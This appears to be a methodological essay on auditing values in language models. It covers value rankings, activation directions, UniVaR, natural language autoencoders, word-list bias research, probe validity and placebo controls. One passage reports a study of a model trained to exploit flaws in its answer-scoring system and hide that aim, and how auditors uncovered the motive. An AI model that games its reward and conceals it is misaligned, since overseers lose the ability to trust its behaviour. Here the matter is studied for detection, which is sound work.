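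Researchers have also turned the catalogue into a test with 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other. Tim Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used it to rank 3,302 values for each of several models. They gave each value i a strength θᵢ so that the probability of it prevailing over value j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ + b))

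where b allows for questions worded to favour one side. For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" was 7.10 above "narrative restraint", so it should prevail more than 99% of the time when the wording is neutral. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap was 1.73, which implies 85%.

With so many values, each appears in only about 27 questions on average. The share of new comparisons that the rankings predicted correctly ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing. A single ranking therefore describes some models much better than others. In a small test on longer conversations, with 20 pairs of values, the rankings also predicted behaviour better than chance.

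Hua and colleagues asked a language model to merge labels with similar meanings, which still left 2,940. Anthropic's manual grouping of nearly the same catalogue left 339, and an earlier grouping left 265. There is evidently no single correct number of values in Claude's conversations, and the way labels are merged determines which distinctions an audit can detect.

The labels can also be hard to interpret on their own. In one question, a volunteer on a criminal case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical advice, and its reply scored two out of six for "legal justice" and zero for "experience sharing". In the ranking, this refusal counts as favoring legal justice over experience sharing, although the user wanted the files to help bring the suspect to justice.

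### From the catalogue to directions

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) uses the catalogue in an audit of activations that tries to predict how training will change a model's values. The audit uses the same 43,960 questions with the list of 265 values. For each question, Claude Opus 4 had written example replies ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value. The audit derives a direction for each value from the model's activations on these replies.

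The researchers then represent the training data in the same space. If the data consists of preferred and rejected replies, they take the difference between the model's activations on the two. If it consists of example replies, they take the difference between the activations on the example and on what the model would have written. They average these differences over the dataset and project the result onto each value direction. They predict that values with larger projections will rise more in the model's ranking after training. The predicted and actual changes were positively correlated for most of the models and datasets.

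The main confound is refusal. For many values, such as respect for intellectual property, the reply that most favours the value is often a refusal. To see how this could explain the predictions, write the direction for value i as

wᵢ = rᵢ c + uᵢ

where c is the difference between refusing and complying, rᵢ is how strongly refusal figures in the examples of value i, and uᵢ is the part specific to that value. If g is the average difference in the training data, the predicted change is

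g · wᵢ = rᵢ (g · c) + g · uᵢ

When the last term is small, the predicted order of all 265 values depends only on rᵢ and on whether training encourages or discourages refusal. If training makes the model refuse more or less often, the actual changes will follow much the same order. The prediction would look successful even though the activations had provided no information about most individual values.

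To reduce this problem, the researchers wrote a new set of questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse. The value changes were less related to refusal on this set, but some relation remained, perhaps because safety-related values tend to change together. On the original questions, the predictions were sometimes better than refusal alone could explain. Still, most of what the method detects may be one or two broad contrasts, which the researchers describe as safe versus unsafe and emotion versus logic.

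Activations clearly outperformed text embeddings on a dataset of faulty computer code. Training on it weakened some safety-related values, and the activations predicted this moderately well, while the text embeddings reflected only harmless programming requests. The method failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. It predicted a safer model because the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones. But the preferred replies were less safe than what the model would have written itself, and training made the model less safe.

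By this stage, the list is based on Claude's words rather than those of the audited models, which belong to the Olmo, Llama and Gemma families. The labels describe Claude's conversations, and Claude wrote the example replies. If an audited model often expresses a value that Claude never does, the audit has no direction for that value.

### A map without names

*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniVaR, a method whose final representation doesn't name values. UniVaR trains a separate program to turn a question and a model's answer into a vector. It doesn't use the audited model's activations.

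The program learns from about a million answers by eight models in up to 25 languages. Training places answers close together if they come from the same model in the same language, and further apart otherwise. The researchers translate everything into English first, so that the program can't simply recognise the language. Each of the study's 127 combinations of model and language counts as one set of values.

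On new questions about values, UniVaR identified the right combination for 20.4% of answers, compared with 4.0% for the best ordinary text representation and 0.8% for guessing. On questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, UniVaR scored 2.6%. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that it captures values and little else. But UniVaR was trained only on questions about values, so it would probably do worse on any other kind. Models can also differ in how often they refuse, hedge or give both sides when answering moral questions, and these differences could help identify a model without revealing its priorities.

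An existing vocabulary also determined what the models talked about, because a language model wrote the training questions from 87 values taken from Schwartz, Hofstede, the World Values Survey and other established sources. The researchers also used value names to interpret the map. ChatGPT's answers in English and Chinese lie far apart, and to explain why, the researchers read examples about vaccination and described one as emphasising liberty and the other social responsibility. Without such names, an auditor can tell that two models differ but not which values they differ on.

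### Describing activations in plain language

Natural language autoencoders describe activations directly in words, without needing a list of values. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and the finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

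This can reveal a motive that the auditor didn't know to look for. The researchers tested it on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this aim. AI agents investigating the model could identify its motive from the descriptions without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the aim that connected them.

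Training still starts with a preferred vocabulary. The first copy writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text and suggested features such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. They say that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted through later training, so a description might be more likely to mention a text's genre than a value the text expresses.

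The descriptions also contain false details. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the text itself. If a description says the model is loyal, there is no passage to check that claim against.

An auditor has to decide which descriptions count before measuring how often something appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to judge whether descriptions showed awareness of being tested, and searched for particular terms to track the hidden motive. An audit of loyalty would need similar rules, which might exclude descriptions that mention "standing by a friend". The auditor can read the descriptions before writing the rules, which is an advantage over using a fixed list.

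The descriptions contain no angles between concepts, so they don't provide a value geometry. The second copy could provide one by turning edited descriptions back into activations. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, which changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time. An auditor could edit a description from loyal to disloyal in the same way and use the difference as a value direction, but would again have to choose a value word and its opposite.

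## Tests of whether an audit could have found something else

An audit will produce a direction for each value word and a cosine for each pair, whatever words are on the list. To find out whether these numbers are evidence about the model, an auditor has to work out what the same procedure would have produced with different words, or with a model that didn't represent the values at all. Researchers faced the same problem earlier, when they used word lists to measure social bias.

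### Word lists in older research

An auditor might compare the word2vec vectors for female and male words with those for pleasant and unpleasant words, to see whether a collection of texts portrays women more negatively than men. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and many gave no reason for their choice of words. One list for domestic work included "mom", so it would link housework with women regardless of who did it in the texts.

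Antoniak and Mimno compared pairs of word lists by drawing a line from the average of one list to the average of the other and ranking the whole vocabulary along it. Their coherence score is the distance between the two lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Wikipedia articles, a female list with "sister", "mother" and "aunt" and its male counterpart scored 0.909. Another published pair, with "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" in the female list, scored 0.375. A researcher who used the second pair might conclude that the articles barely distinguish women from men.

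A high score doesn't show that a list is good. Antoniak and Mimno also built lists from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. On newspaper articles, a list of units of length paired with a list containing "example" and "instance" scored 1.000, although the difference between them isn't a bias.

Antoniak and Mimno hadn't released their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote it from the description. They reproduced most of the results, including the wide variation between female word lists from different papers. In the original study, pairs of lists with similar meanings gave a less dominant direction, but they found this relationship almost absent or slightly reversed in two collections of book reviews. A list that works on one collection of texts may therefore fail on another.

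In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked models from six companies to rate how wrong various acts were and explain their ratings. Kirgis scored the explanations on a word2vec axis for each moral foundation, running from vice to virtue and built from words in the Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. xAI's models used less language of care and fairness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scoring the same explanations on a non-moral axis, such as hot against cold, would show whether the models differ there too, perhaps because some write more plainly.

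The original dictionary has no entries for liberty. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) had Gemma-4-31B write ten, including "free", "unfettered", "tyranny" and "control". The thesis used these words in prompts that gave small models a moral profile, not for scoring. A scoring dictionary that included "control" would count a text about temperature control as a violation of liberty. Entries written by people have the same weakness, since the vice words for loyalty include every word that begins with "foreign".

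### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Auditors who work with activations usually test a direction by checking whether it separates new examples of the value from other texts. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that a direction can pass this test perfectly and still measure something else as well. Let T be 1 if a text expresses the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let N do the same for some other feature, which Klein calls a nuisance. Compare the scores

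s₁ = T  and  s₂ = T + 0.8N

The score s₂ is at least 1 for every text with the target and at most 0.8 for every text without it. Both scores therefore separate the two groups without error, but only s₂ changes when somebody adds the nuisance to a text.

If the directions for two unrelated values both contained the nuisance at this strength, their cosine would be about 0.39, even though each direction identified its own value perfectly.

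s₂ lacks discriminant validity. A measure has this property if it doesn't respond to a different concept when the target concept stays the same. The two concepts can still be correlated. If honest people tend to be kind, a test of honesty will give kind people higher scores on average, but among equally honest people, it shouldn't give the kinder ones higher scores.

Klein tested four combinations of target and nuisance in two models, with 70 directions for each combination. The directions came from seven layers and three methods, including the difference of means and linear probes. In the training texts, target and nuisance matched 90% of the time. Klein then applied the directions to pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance, such as a biography before and after a change of pronouns and first name. Sensitivity is the average change in score divided by the gap between texts with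 and without the target. At 0 the edit has no net effect, and at 1 it has as much effect as changing the target. Among directions whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, sensitivity varied widely:

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
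| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06. Picking the most accurate direction did not reliably avoid sensitivity, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

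Most of the problem came from the training examples. In ordinary product reviews, first-person words are unrelated to whether the opinion is negative, but the directions responded to them once the training texts linked the two. When target and nuisance were independent in training, the average effect mostly disappeared, but it remained as high as 0.28 for restaurant reviews in Qwen. The cosine between the models' directions for food and service ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, so balancing the examples wasn't enough for a difference of means to separate them.

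Using development data, which are labelled texts set aside for choosing between directions, did lead to better choices. Klein chose the direction that best identified the target in texts where the target and nuisance disagreed, such as those about male nurses and female surgeons. In Qwen, this lowered sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13 and sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54. When Klein also considered probes trained after removing the nuisance direction from the activations, the sensitivities fell to 0.03 for gender and 0.34 for food, with almost no loss of accuracy. These checks don't require edited texts, but they do require labels for the nuisance, so an auditor still has to think of it beforehand.

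The argument about s₁ and s₂ applies to any concept, including loyalty. The dependence on training examples very probably carries over to values, because auditors use the same methods and their examples often contain such links. For example, the published harmful acts in the study by Cho and colleagues all involve technology. But Klein tested no value concepts, sparse autoencoder features or larger models, so the size of the effect for values is unknown. The experiments also didn't cover steering or the angles among a list of directions.

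Clean edits may be harder to make for values. Klein's closest case to a moral concept was toxicity in comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance variable. The two language models judging the edits jointly accepted only 13% of one set of swaps and 29% of another, mostly because naming a different group changed what the comment claimed. Similarly, replacing a friend with a stranger in a story about loyalty may remove the loyalty.

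When the nuisance is another value on the list, removing its direction would also remove what the auditor wants to measure. To test whether a model links care with fairness, it is better to balance the examples, so that any remaining overlap is more likely to come from the model.

### Control labels

An auditor can shuffle the value names among the texts and repeat the whole audit to rule out results that would appear without any information about values. For example, the average cosine between the vectors in a centred list would hardly change, because centring largely determines it.

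Some versions of this check are almost certain to pass. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, then retrained them on random labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test texts fell to about 50%. Random labels contain no information about these concepts, so accuracy would have fallen whatever the original probes had learned.

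In the same study, averaging the model's input vectors, before the first layer had processed anything, was enough to detect ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes that read the last token in later layers reached about 92%. A fair baseline for those probes is therefore closer to 87% than to 50%, because most of the signal was already in the choice of words.

Claims about geometry need a different control from claims about accuracy. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles labels to test whether a classifier can separate two sets of conditions. To test whether directions line up across conditions, it scrambles the order of the activation dimensions separately for each condition. This second control would be too weak for a value audit, because scrambling also destroys similarity that comes from a shared writing style.

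### A placebo list of equal size

A placebo list contains concepts that aren't values, and the auditor treats it exactly like the real list. Comparing the results from the two lists rules out patterns that would appear for any list of that size built in the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor studies six values and predicts that kindness, fairness and patience will form one group and courage, ambition and independence another. A language model writes 40 sentences for each value, and the auditor contrasts them all with one pool of neutral text. The average cosine is 0.50 for the six pairs within groups and 0.38 for the nine pairs across groups, a gap of 0.12. The average over all 15 pairs is 0.43.

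On reading the sentences, the auditor notices that kindness, fairness and patience mostly appear in scenes at home, and the other three at work. The auditor therefore makes 19 placebo lists, each with three household activities, such as cooking and sweeping, and three office activities, such as filing and printing. The same model writes the same number of sentences, and the neutral pool, layer and formula stay the same. The p-value is

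p = (1 + placebo lists scoring at least as high) / (1 + all placebo lists)

| Invented result | Six values | Average placebo list | Placebo lists at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0 of 19 | 0.05 |
| Gap between within-group and across-group pairs | 0.12 | 0.08 | 6 of 19 | 0.35 |

The values have more in common with each other than the activities do, but there is no longer evidence that the values form two groups. Whether an example is set at home or at work accounts for two thirds of the gap by itself, so the auditor should write new examples that place every value in both settings.

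The higher average cosine may also reflect emotion rather than morality, because filing and sweeping involve little emotion. Reblitz-Richardson leaves the same possibility open for six moral directions, whose average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts. An audit could test this with a placebo list of emotional but morally neutral events, such as winning a race or falling ill.

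Control lists have changed conclusions before. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) applied them to older bias tests and found that, with the short word lists researchers typically used, there was usually no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

Auditors also have to count the placebo results correctly. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) compares two moral steering directions with 100 placebo pairs of random directions, measuring how much the outcome depends on which direction comes first. The real pair scored 0.719, the random pairs averaged 0.915, and the reported p-value is below 0.0001. But the real pair was at the 8th percentile, so about eight random pairs scored as low or lower, which gives a p-value of about (8 + 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.09. With 100 random pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01.

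### New examples, reordered labels and rival theories

Taking examples from a second source helps to rule out the possibility that a finding reflects one writer's habits. Abdelwahab and colleagues drew their training and test sentences from the same model with the same prompt, and they acknowledge that test accuracy may therefore not reflect accuracy on new text. A value auditor could compute one geometry from sentences by a language model and another from sentences by people, then correlate the two. That correlation also limits how well either geometry can fit a theory. If the two have independent errors and correlate at 0.5, even a correct theory should correlate with each at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

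Reordering a theory's labels, as Han and colleagues did with Schwartz's circle, shows whether a random order would often fit as well as the theory's. The test needs enough possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. Ten values have 181,440 distinct orders around a circle, but six moral foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six moral directions form the individualizing and binding groups, and with so few arrangements the p-value couldn't be below 0.10, twice the usual threshold of 0.05.

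An older bias test can mislead by giving opposite results for different comparison words. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) deliberately chose words that made "door" more male than "curtain" when the comparison words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0, because two words can be arranged in only two ways and the test counts only arrangements that score strictly higher than the observed one. Counting the observed arrangement too would give a p-value of 0.5.

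A theory can beat every random order and still be worse than another theory, so the auditor should also try a rival taxonomy on the same activations. One candidate is morality as cooperation, which derives seven moral domains from evolutionary game theory. It separates duties to family from loyalty to a wider group, while the Moral Foundations Dictionary lists "family" and "nation" together under loyalty. An auditor could compute one direction for family duties and another for group loyalty, then check whether the two are closer to each other than to the direction for fairness. To compare the full taxonomies, the auditor should score both on new texts, because seven categories can fit the original texts better than six just by being more flexible.

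### Behaviour outside the list

A direction may track how texts mention a value without being related to what the model does. Checking whether the direction predicts behaviour that the word list wasn't built around helps to rule this out. In older bias research, such predictions did poorly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared scores from word lists with bias in applications such as hate-speech detection and found that the two did not correlate.

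Even putting value words directly into a prompt affects choices unreliably. In Lekkerkerker's experiment, 45 of the 64 moral profiles reduced contradictions between stated values and chosen actions in Qwen 2.5-3B, but only 13 did in Llama 3.2-1B.

A suitable test of a value audit would be to use the loyalty direction to predict which of several models will conceal a colleague's mistake. People who haven't seen the value list should score the models' choices, so that its definitions don't influence the result. The spill-over predictions by Liu and colleagues don't meet this standard because they covered only principles on the list.

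### In defence of starting from a theory

A theory-led audit can go wrong in many ways, but its prediction is easier to disprove than a pattern found by computing the directions first and seeing what appears. Six values can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and an auditor who has already seen the cosines can pick the grouping that fits best and then think of a reason for it. Moral Foundations Theory proposed its grouping before anyone had computed these directions, so its prediction could fail.

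*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument about research on model internals generally. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. When several explanations fit the data equally well, considering more of them raises the risk of settling on a false one. Psychologists responded to failed replications in their field partly by preregistering studies, which means publishing the prediction and the analysis plan before collecting data.

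An auditor who chooses the theory in advance can still try different methods and report the best fit. For example, Abootorabi and colleagues found a fit to Schwartz's circle, but it depended heavily on the method and the mix of texts. A useful prediction therefore has to specify the method, layer, contrast and type of text as well as the theory.

An auditor can also test an open search by repeating the entire search on shuffled labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for the feature that differed most between two groups of texts, with a difference of 31.55. In 200 searches with shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. Chance differences from searching many features can't explain a result that large, but the test doesn't show that a researcher's name for the feature is accurate.

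To test a name, the auditor has to derive a new prediction from it. Suppose that the directions for care and sanctity turn out to be unusually similar, although Moral Foundations Theory puts the two in different groups. One could explain this afterwards by saying that both concern the body, care through injury and sanctity through contamination. If so, the pairing should weaken when the care examples are about hurt feelings and the sanctity examples are about desecrated shrines.
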